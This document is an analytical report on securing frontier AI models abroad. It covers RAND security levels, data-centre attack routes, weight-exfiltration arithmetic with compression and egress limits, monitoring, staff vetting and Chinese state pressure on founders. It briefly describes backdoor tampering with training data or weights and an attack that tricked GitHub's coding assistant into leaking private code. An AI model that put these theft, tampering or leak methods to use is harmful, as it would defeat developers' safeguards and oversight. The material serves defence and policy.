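The Economist (2026) argued that the treatment of Manus could backfire. Founders who cannot sell to foreigners will never get full value for their companies, so they have more reason to take their ideas abroad early. The legal theory behind the decision strengthens this incentive, because if China's claim rests on work done in China, a founder can weaken it by doing less there. Manus spent about three years in China before it moved. A founder who has studied the case might start in Singapore instead, and China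 would lose those years of work, jobs and training as well as the company.

Leaving China early does not fully protect founders who remain Chinese citizens from state control. The two Manus founders already worked in Singapore, but officials gained leverage over them when they came to Beijing for a meeting. The obvious lesson for other founders abroad is to stay away, and China would then also lose the investment and eventual return of people who might otherwise have kept ties with home.

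The travel limits may push engineers the same way. ThePrint warns that they could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and keep staff, and force ambitious engineers to choose earlier between staying and leaving. Officials choose whom to restrict by their importance, so young researchers can expect success to bring restrictions, perhaps on a spouse and children too. This gives those who want to leave a reason to do so before the government notices them.

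The restrictions show little sign of having hurt Chinese AI so far. In December 2026 the best Chinese open model was still only about three months behind the best closed models on sale. But the travel approvals became public only in May, and a loss of graduates or founders would take years to affect models. The restrictions may also have kept some valuable people in the country, though nobody outside the government can count how many wanted to leave but didn't.

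Some Chinese experts prefer a lighter approach. In June 2025 the economist Yao Yang urged the government to help companies transfer technology abroad rather than treat this as a security matter, according to Pekingnology's *Yao Yang calls for homegrown confidence and openness*. A former Chinese trade official told The Economist that China cannot fully benefit from its inventions unless it can export them.

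China's restrictions also affect foreign companies. A developer buying a start-up with Chinese roots should make Chinese approval a condition of closing, as Peng and colleagues recommend, and keep the two companies' staff and systems apart until approval arrives. It also needs to consider its Chinese employees. If one of them brought controlled know-how from a previous job in China, officials could use Order 841 to stop that person from leaving the country after a family visit. Someone who knows the developer's secrets would then be stuck in China, where the developer could offer little help.

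## Securing the data centre

A data centre needs its own security because export licences and travel bans don't stop a technician who is already beside the machines. How much security it needs depends on who might attack it. Developers and researchers usually discuss this in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity") and pairs each grade with a security level from SL1 to SL5.

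### Attackers, routes and levels

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Encrypted weights in guarded cloud data centres; access lists and logs; a second login factor |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware login keys; outside security tests |
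| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled staff (OC3) | A few central copies; software that resists copying; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state services (OC4) | Physically separate machines; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption in use; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | An isolated network or tamper-proof modules; armed guards; nobody works alone; eight layers |

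A layer counts as independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed. RAND also suggests increasing the security team from at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the company if that is more, at SL3 to about 100 people at SL4.

The same intelligence service can be an OC4 or an OC5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the model. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

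RAND lists 38 routes to a model's weights in nine groups. Fifteen of them, in four groups, are familiar from other kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, breaking the system that checks who may log in, and getting round it through a misconfigured server or a forgotten copy. Another five are specific to AI, such as distillation and flaws in machine-learning software. Three involve tapping cables, picking up a machine's electrical or radio emissions, or reaching a network that has no outside connection. Seven involve physical access, from a planted device to a military takeover. Three go through suppliers and five through people, for example by bribery or extortion. RAND found real cases of most of the 38, and judged that eight are probably feasible only for a state.

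A host state has its biggest advantage in the last four groups, which contain 18 of the routes, because it can send inspectors, pressure suppliers and question employees without breaking its own law. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, but warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power within their own borders.

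### What developers have reached

Developers publicly claim to have reached about SL3 at most. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that wrote the draft SL5 standard, and presented the estimate as her own impression.

Anthropic wrote in a February 2026 risk report that it protects its main models' weights against most non-state attackers. It excluded states and sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". This level of protection is roughly SL3 without the protection against the most dangerous employees. Other developers have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

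Developers accept that they will need stronger security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which accepts about SL2 for models that could help with cyber attacks but recommends SL4 for models that automate AI research, and says the whole field would have to adopt SL4 together. Anthropic's policy also recommends SL4 to the industry, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Because both policies present SL4 as a step for the whole industry, each company is free to wait for the others.

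In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme to get there. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, published in March 2026, starts with buildings and hardware because companies must plan those years ahead.

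### The warnings from Gladstone and IAPS

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying American AI data centres and visited one with former special forces soldiers who specialise in cyber-espionage. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the findings, released in April 2025. Gladstone judged that even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate, were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage. One attack, whose details it withheld, would cost about $20,000 and could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. If the site has a five-year working life, the outage would waste $200 million to $400 million, at least 10,000 times what the attacker spent.

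Gladstone's sources also described two attacks. In one, someone stole intellectual property from a large American company's AI data centre. The other targeted a single component and would have shut the site for months if it had worked. Gladstone named neither the companies nor the attackers, so outsiders can't check either account. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that one serious weakness had gone unfixed for months after staff reported it. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

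After consulting 21 experts, IAPS similarly found that AI data centres were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that those outside the West would be especially vulnerable. Companies are likely to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. IAPS says building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and Gladstone's co-author Edouard Harris fears that dozens of sites may prove impossible to upgrade.

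IAPS recommended a security standard for AI data centres, public money for research, a way for companies to share incidents with governments, and a shift away from Chinese suppliers for key components. The US standards agency has started work on the standard. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for it published in July 2026, covers the computing systems but leaves the building, power and cooling to separate work. Those are the parts a local partner is most likely to run at a foreign site.

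### The building

At SL3, RAND calls for at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the machines, hourly patrols, and monthly searches for planted devices. At SL4, no individual or pair can get in without further approval. SL5 adds armed guards, weekly equipment inspections and a ban on working alone.

The draft SL5 standard also borrows from the rooms where American agencies handle secret material. These rooms have unbroken walls, almost no windows, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Shielding keeps radio signals in, and special equipment smooths the power supply, because a chip's power use changes with the calculation it is doing. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites an attack, described in the Gladstone report, that reconstructed a small model's architecture from power use alone. Doing this to a frontier model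 spread over thousands of chips would be much harder. But FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified settings, existing standards rarely call for enough protection against such leaks.

A partner that runs the substation can record the data centre's power use for years without trespassing. Even an ordinary meter would show when a large training run starts and stops. The developer can hide more of this pattern by installing its own power conditioning and batteries in the part of the building it controls.

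A developer abroad should hire its own guards for the machine rooms, even if the partner guards the fence, and should replace broken hardware itself. Guo and Tomlinson report that parts in the largest AI data centres fail daily and sometimes hourly, so a partner that handles repairs has a reason to be next to the machines all the time. Neither measure stops soldiers or police with a warrant, so the developer also has to make sure that any entry to the rooms is obvious to its staff at home.

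### Equipment and suppliers

An attacker can tamper with a server, a cable or a cooling unit before it reaches the data centre. Attackers often target firmware, the software built into components, because it runs beneath the operating system. According to Guo and Tomlinson, malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and hold subcontractors to the same rules as the main contractor. Where possible, developers should also buy parts that do the same job from different suppliers. They would protect each link between sites with two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

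Many components, including generators and transformers, come mostly or entirely from China and take years to arrive. Gladstone expects China to delay replacements if it wants a damaged site to stay closed. Thiergart thinks moving production elsewhere would take longer than developers have, so other controls have to compensate.

A local partner that buys the equipment may choose the cheapest bidder, and the host's customs officers can hold a crate for a week without explanation. A developer can ship sensitive parts itself in sealed containers, inspect randomly chosen units and keep spare transformers nearby. Idle spares are expensive, but they cost far less than losing the site for six months.

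### Encryption in use and checks on the chips

Stored weights are easy to encrypt, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted copy in a sealed-off part of the processor, which the machine's operator can't read with ordinary software. When the chip starts, it measures its own software, signs the result with a secret key stored in the hardware, and sends it to the developer. A server in the developer's home country releases the decryption key only if the software is the approved version.

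RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights. RAND set three conditions for using it:

- The sealed area must withstand physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the sealed area and never leave it.
- The chip must run only audited code that can output the model's answers and nothing else.

AI chips did not meet the first condition in 2024 and still did not in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues report that the makers' security claims for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on a separate general-purpose processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Chipmakers take years to develop new security features, so a developer has to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

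Physical attack is the main worry in a building that belongs to someone else. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that weights on rented machines are exposed as they move between chips and memory, at a level below the software that keeps customers apart. Its defence keeps rearranging the data, which makes stolen pieces harder, but not impossible, to reassemble. The draft SL5 standard calls for encrypting the traffic between chips and for chips that detect tampering and possibly erase their contents in response.

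Encryption keys held outside the host country protect the weights if the host seizes a site while its machines are off. They offer less protection against a landlord who secretly examines running machines, which hold the weights in usable form. The strongest protection RAND proposes is a sealed module that stores the weights, runs the model and has no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still lists it as a research goal.

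### Few and narrow interfaces

Any route to the weights can be used to steal them. At SL3, even authorised staff use a model through software that prevents them from reading the weights file. A service for customers might accept and return only text. At SL4, outside connections pass through simple, special-purpose hardware that cannot run an intruder's program.

The draft SL5 standard puts each copy of a protected model in a "weight enclave", a small network inside a larger isolated one. Researchers cannot type commands into it, and all code must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Many researchers would hate these restrictions because, as RAND notes, popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights.

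An enclave also has to fit inside one facility, with no direct network link to another. The draft acknowledges that this may rule out training one model across several sites. Under this rule, a developer could not combine chips in Texas and Abu Dhabi for a single run, and a campus dispersed across the Emirates to survive missiles would have the same problem.

A local operator will ask for its own interfaces for maintenance, billing or legal compliance. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as its computing provider. This is true if the provider's administrators can access the machines' memory. The contract should therefore give the operator access only to the power and cooling supply, not to the machines.

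### Egress limits

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. If a data centre's connections can send out only 10 gigabytes, no thief can get more than 10 gigabytes through them, however clever the attack, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. An egress limit turns this into a delay. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or 27 minutes

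16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 16,000,000 seconds, or 185 days

The first is an ordinary fast connection and the second is a very slow one. For SL4, RAND suggests a stricter hardware limit of about 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years.

A thief can compress a model's weights before moving them out of the data centre. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed far more if the thief is willing to repair the model with further training afterwards, and estimates that this could make them 16 to 100 times smaller.

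| Limit on outgoing data | Full 2 terabytes | A quarter | A sixteenth | A hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days | 2 days |
| 5 per cent of the weights a year | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months | 10 weeks |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Brown and colleagues showed the sixteenfold reduction on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which lost little accuracy. The higher figures are based largely on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights resembled the originals. Kimi K3's published files also leave less room for compression. They already use only about 4.5 bits per weight, so reducing them to one bit would shrink them by a factor of about 4.5. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of the file or less.

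A bandwidth limit works if stealing the model takes longer than the model stays valuable. Open models catch up in about three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. At that pace, a limit of 1 megabit per second fails if the thief compresses the model sixteenfold, though the 5 per cent limit is still strict enough.

Such tight limits suit training and research, but not a busy service. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users would receive 300 gigabytes a day, so the site would legitimately send out as much data as the whole model contains every week. Text compresses much better than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing outgoing text to allow tighter limits. It also suggests keeping the best model behind a weaker one, which writes the full replies and sends only short questions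 to the better model. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether limits can work without disrupting legitimate use. Anthropic has used some form of these limits since at least May 2025.

These figures apply only if the thief has to use the limited connection. IAPS warns about covert channels and the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines. A forgotten link of 100 megabits per second would carry the full file out in under two days, and someone could also walk out with it on a portable drive. At a partner's site, someone else owns the cables and ducts, so the developer should put the limiting hardware inside its own locked room and account for every wire that leaves it, including those for fire alarms and cooling.

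### Monitoring

Slowing a theft also gives the developer time to notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance of catching the thief each day:

chance of escaping detection = (1 − daily chance of detection)^days

If the chance of being caught is 1 per cent a day, a thief who needs 185 days to steal the file succeeds 16 per cent of the time. Compressing the file cuts the time needed to 12 days and raises the success rate to 89 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and a careful intruder may be harder to catch.

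A thief may hide stolen data in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced those answers. It also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match a request from outside. Some older tricks, such as fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when opened, are less certain to help. RAND includes these traps among its measures, although many of its experts thought they were ineffective.

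Monitoring depends on records that an intruder cannot alter. At SL4, logs travel over one-way hardware to a separate network. A developer abroad should also send a copy to its home country continuously, because a partner who runs the cameras and the control room can erase an evening's records. The host can still cut the connection, so the machines should stop receiving new keys when the logs stop arriving. A cut cable would then cause an outage, and the developer will need spare capacity elsewhere to tolerate false alarms.

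### Sabotage and hidden changes

A saboteur can damage equipment outright, as in the $20,000 attack Gladstone describes. Quieter sabotage might slow a training run by a few per cent or spoil some of its results, and the developer could spend months looking for a mistake in its own research. Thiergart expects the motive for sabotage to grow as rivals catch up, because a state that already has a comparable model gains little by stealing another but could gain a lot by delaying its competitor.

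The most serious form of tampering changes the model itself. Someone who alters the training data or the weights could give the model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then writes insecure code or leaks information. The developer would lose part of its control over the model without knowing it.

Egress limits make it harder to steal a huge file, but they do not stop a saboteur, who may only need to get a small one in. The draft SL5 standard therefore requires all outside data to be held in a separate area until software has screened it, with people reviewing whatever the software flags. The standard acknowledges that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

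A finished model is easier to protect than one still in training. The developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the approved weights at home and compare it with that of the copy abroad to detect any change. During training, the weights change constantly, so there is no approved version to compare them with. The developer could rerun a sample of the training steps on machines at home and look for differences, but faulty chips can also cause them. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective processors that pass factory tests and then give wrong results without raising an error, so a saboteur could plausibly blame the differences on faulty hardware.

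A host that controls power or cooling can make machines fail without logging in to them, by destabilising the power supply or letting the room overheat, and can then blame the weather. The developer needs its own sensors to distinguish accidental faults from interference. It should also avoid training a new model anywhere it would have to rely on the host's account of what went wrong.

### AI that finds software flaws

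Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software used to take rare skill. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find such a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. By April 2026, Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

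RAND's levels assume that each grade of attacker can exploit more secret flaws than the one below, so the number of independent layers of defence doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5. A criminal group with a strong hacking model may now attack software as well as some states could in 2024, so SL3 may no longer be enough against the criminals it was meant to stop. Such a group still cannot send police into a data centre or tamper with a shipment of servers. A host state gains less from the new models because it already had these other ways in.

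Developers also have less time to fix software flaws. RAND's SL3 allows seven days to install critical updates on working systems. Guo and Tomlinson report that attackers exploit flaws much sooner after publication than they did in 2018. They expect AI to shorten that time further. An isolated site is harder to reach but slower to update, because each change must be tested and signed.

Frontier developers can use the same models to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, often before anyone else has those models. This works best where there is little software to search. A narrow interface with a few thousand lines of code can be checked completely, while an ordinary cloud system has millions of lines and dozens of suppliers. The partner's cooling and door controls need the same search, so the contract must require the partner to allow it and fix what the developer finds.

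### Whether any site can resist a determined state

RAND's experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker. Others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. There is too little public evidence to settle this.

The SL5 draft leaves important questions open, including whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state and whether private companies can vet their own staff well enough. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a developer could keep serving customers at all under SL5. The draft's network is isolated from the public internet, so it is meant for training and internal research.

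Defences can be worth their cost even if a determined state could eventually beat them. An intelligence service that needs two years and a team of insiders to steal one model will steal fewer models, and may get each one only after it has lost its value. This reasoning is weaker for a host state, which can enter the building openly and may not care who notices. To build an SL5 site in Abu Dhabi, a developer would need the government to accept armed guards it does not command, around rooms its own police are not allowed to enter.

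## Vetting staff and limiting what each office knows

Even an SL5 data centre protects only what is inside it. Researchers still know their methods when they leave work, so research offices abroad need their own protection.

### Why insights leak more easily than weights

A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and restrict what leaves them, but it cannot confine a training method this way because its staff have to discuss the method to use and improve it. The same method may exist in code, in a slide for executives, in a chat thread and in the memories of thirty engineers, and a spy needs only one of these. Limiting outbound traffic to 1 megabit per second would make the theft of two terabytes of weights take six months, but a two-page memo would still get through in a fraction of a second.

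An intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, exposing details of how the company designed its AI, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*.

In a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six were not on RAND's earlier list for model weights, and most of these involve watching, listening or talking. For example, a stranger at a conference might tell a researcher that a certain technique never works on large models, and the researcher might explain why it does. The study also cites tests from 2016 in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, often within 15 minutes.

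Employees who change jobs can also take what they know to a competitor. California law voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining one. British courts will enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to keep some British staff out of rival companies for up to a year. Many insights lose much of their value in a year, so on this point a London office may be safer than one in San Francisco, although these agreements can't stop former employees from telling friends what they know.

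### RAND's five insight levels

RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) cover the same five grades of attacker as its security levels (SLs) for model weights. Each ISL builds on the measures in the corresponding SL and in the lower ISLs. A developer can choose different levels for weights and methods, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its methods.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | What staff would notice |
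|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No divisions; any employee may be able to read any team's work | Confidentiality agreements and security software on laptops |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Security training; no secrets in personal messages; formal exit procedures |
| ISL3 | Named compartments with codewords, access lists and monitored transfers | Background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour; no personal devices |
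| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people needed to open the most sensitive work | Travel approval; reporting of relationships; searches on the way out; review of publications |
| ISL5 | Physically separate sites; nobody works in two top compartments | Government clearance or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

The study illustrates the levels with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data. In a company with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2 she gets a summary through her manager. At ISL3 the summary travels through a logged channel, and the first transfer between the two teams sets off an alert. At ISL4 two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark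 that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she does not know who works on the recipe, and two people together hand her the summary on a storage device.

From ISL2 upwards, a thief who takes over Dr Chen's account gets a page about data and not the recipe. Fewer people can also give the recipe away. If each person who knows it has the same small, independent chance of leaking it in a year:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^people

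If each person who knows a recipe has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak that year is 39 per cent when 500 people know it and 5 per cent when 50 do. The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, but limiting the recipe to fewer people reduces the risk whatever the exact figure is.

### Where the framework has gaps

The RAND study's "gap scores" compare what experts thought attackers could do with what they thought the proposed measures would stop. RAND used the scores to adjust the levels, and the study does not rate any developer. Even at ISL4, a company would still struggle to detect an employee planted by an intelligence service. Separate encryption keys limit what that person can steal but do not reveal who they are.

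AI coding assistants can also leak secrets. An assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest one team's secret method to an engineer on another. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could trick GitHub's assistant into leaking code from private projects. The simplest remedy is to give the assistant the same permissions as the person using it.

The experts agreed on the basic measures and on the need to compartmentalize information. They disagreed about shielded and soundproofed rooms, which most experts from intelligence agencies thought essential and some from ordinary cybersecurity thought poor value. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as a field of expertise, so the study is better evidence on how spies work than on how much its measures would slow research.

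Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that many developers may already meet ISL1 and ISL2, and that ISL3 resembles what defence contractors do. ISL4 and ISL5 could take years to prepare and might require government help. Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic below RAND's level 3. This appears to refer to the scale for weights, and neither company has a published score for insights. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of quietly removing from its safety policy a commitment to strong protection against insiders.

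### What each office may know

US export law leaves developers to decide most of what they share with their foreign offices, because its rules on sharing technology with foreign colleagues do not cover methods of training language models. A developer can start by considering how easily someone could carry a method away and how useful it would be elsewhere. A trick that takes a minute to explain and improves any model should stay with a small team at home, especially if outsiders could not infer it from the finished product. Software that speeds up one model on one type of chip is harder to carry away and less useful to a thief, so a foreign office can work on it more safely. The same applies to a method that the company plans to publish in two months.

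Suppose a developer in San Francisco has 300 researchers in London and 40 sales engineers in Abu Dhabi. The engineers need to use the finished model and write software for customers, but they do not need the training code. The researchers need much more access, and the developer could give them a little of every project or all of one project. Giving them all of one project is safer, because a spy in London would learn that project well and almost nothing about the rest. But the company could lose the project if the London office closed, so a small team in San Francisco should keep an up-to-date copy and know how to continue the work.

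Each project should have a list of people who can access its code, and the project's owner, not the local office manager, should approve changes to the list. The list must also apply to conversations. Otherwise, a London researcher visiting San Francisco for a fortnight could hear from colleagues about work they aren't allowed to see on the company's servers.

ISL5 may be incompatible with a research office abroad. It limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. At Google DeepMind, that could exclude some leaders in London from the company's best work. A developer that expects to need ISL5 within a few years should not build its core research team abroad now.

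### Vetting under different countries' laws

American law forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. It also bars most of them from preferring citizens to refugees, unless a law or government contract requires it. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, which had said that export controls prevented it from hiring refugees. The department dropped the case in 2025. An AI developer would have a weaker argument than a rocket company, because its training methods are not on the export control list.

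Huxiu reports that security specialists recommend checking employees' finances and social contacts, and even using lie detectors. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.

In Britain, an employer can ask for a basic criminal record check, but it can obtain government clearance for its staff only through an approved sponsor, normally for government work. British equality law covers nationality as well as ethnic origin. In Germany, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before installing software that monitors employees' behaviour. Such monitoring is one of the main measures at ISL3. In the UAE, a developer that asks the police to check an applicant relies on the government it may be trying to guard against.

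A developer can avoid many of these problems by asking everyone with the same access the same questions about second jobs, outside funding, serious debts and contact with foreign officials. An applicant's nationality is weak evidence of any of these. Lawyers in each country still have to approve the questions and decide how long the company may keep the answers.

Vetting staff only when they are hired is not enough. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying files, so even a perfect check when he was hired in 2019 would probably have found nothing. A company should give new employees access gradually and review each person's access whenever they change projects.

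### Applicants with false identities

A background check doesn't help if the applicant is using someone else's identity. In 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer who had passed four video interviews and a background check. He was a North Korean using a stolen American identity, and his company laptop began loading malicious software as soon as he received it. KnowBe4 said he had gained no access to its systems. US prosecutors have since said that North Koreans worked at more than 100 American companies. They said many of the workers had help from people in the United States, who kept the company laptops in their homes and let the workers log in from abroad.

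Many of these workers mainly want to earn money for their government, but the same method would get a spy into an AI company. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned investors before its November 2026 listing that it expected applicants "seeking employment under false identities" to keep targeting it. It did not say in the warning how many had tried or whether any had succeeded. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic described the attempts as having already happened.

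Meeting applicants in person stops most of this. The company can compare the applicant's face with an original identity document, repeat the comparison on the first day and hand over the laptop in person. A foreign office makes this easier, because someone applying in Singapore can be checked at the local office and, if hired, collect the laptop there instead of receiving it by post.

### Staff under pressure from a foreign state

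A genuine employee can become a risk if a government threatens their parents. Anthropic's filing also warns that state-backed actors could pressure existing employees. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the government can now stop some technology workers who visit home from leaving again.

At ISL4, RAND recommends that staff with the most sensitive access report any relationship that could expose them to coercion. It gives much less guidance on how the company should respond, which matters more to the employee. Someone who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat will probably keep quiet, and the foreign intelligence service can then use that silence against them too.

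A developer can promise in writing that employees who report a threat will not lose pay or rank. It can provide an independent lawyer, help relatives apply for visas and offer an introduction to the FBI or its local equivalent. If an employee has to move to less sensitive work for a while, the developer should agree on a date to review the decision.

The company can also make threatening its staff less useful. If opening a secret file takes two people, either of them can truthfully tell an intelligence officer that they cannot get it alone. Not publishing who works on which project also helps. But the company cannot protect an employee's relatives in Shanghai or Riyadh, and it should tell staff this before they accept the most sensitive jobs.

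### What developers do in late 2026

OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI official, Aristedes Mahairas, has run its corporate security since August 2025. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that turnstiles and "tented spaces" separate parts of its offices, and that visitor meeting rooms are in a different zone from private ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

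Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Some companies pay these specialists $500,000 a year. Huxiu gives a similar count for OpenAI, which rose from nine to 22 in a year. It also describes an OpenAI advertisement for an investigator with eight years' experience and a US security clearance. A similar job in early 2024 required three years.

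These measures combine parts of ISL3 and ISL4, but hiring figures do not show whether they work. Most of the public detail is about offices in California. A former FBI agent has useful contacts there but fewer in Singapore, and has no authority in either place.

### What secrecy costs

Compartments slow research because people cannot use results they do not know about. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was on the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. One person told the newspaper that employees had access to either everything or nothing. Teams may repeat each other's failed experiments, which is expensive when experiments take up most of a developer's research computing. No public study has measured the loss, so estimates of it are mostly guesses.

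Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check safety work. A researcher who finds that a training method makes models deceptive may be unable to describe the problem without describing the method. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, mainly for commercial reasons. A developer can use a security rule as an excuse for the same delay. Developers can reduce the harm by letting a few outside safety researchers into a compartment on the same terms as staff, and by giving someone other than the project's head the final decision on what to publish.

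OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. He had earlier sent the board a memo warning that the company was badly protected against foreign spies. He said a personnel official had told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist. OpenAI denied that his warnings led to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, other employees could conclude that raising concerns about espionage was risky.

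### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth who worked at American institutions, 38 per cent took their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States. The figures include researchers at universities and are based on where people studied, not where they were born. Even so, a developer that refused to hire anyone from China could lose access to more than a third of the best candidates.

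After the OpenAI arrest, a conservative American website published *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in October 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, estimated a 90 per cent chance that Chinese spies were working at both OpenAI and Anthropic. No public case has confirmed this estimate.

Even if he is right, finding the spies without accusing innocent people would be difficult. Suppose that a company of 5,000 has five spies, and that its monitoring flags 80 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of everyone else:

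spies flagged: 5 × 0.8 = 4

honest staff flagged: 4,995 × 0.01 = 50

Only 4 of the 54 people flagged (7 per cent) would be spies. If investigators looked more closely at Chinese staff, most of the innocent people they questioned would be Chinese, and their colleagues would notice.

### The China Initiative

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department ran a broader campaign, the China Initiative, to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China. But it also charged many academics with hiding from American grant agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding.

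In December 2021 MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases, of which only 19 included charges under the main law against economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Of the 148 people charged, almost 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Several cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after an FBI agent admitted using false information about him. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a year after arresting him. But the department also successfully prosecuted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had invited a GE Aviation engineer to give a paid talk in China to try to get the company's jet engine secrets.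 He was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

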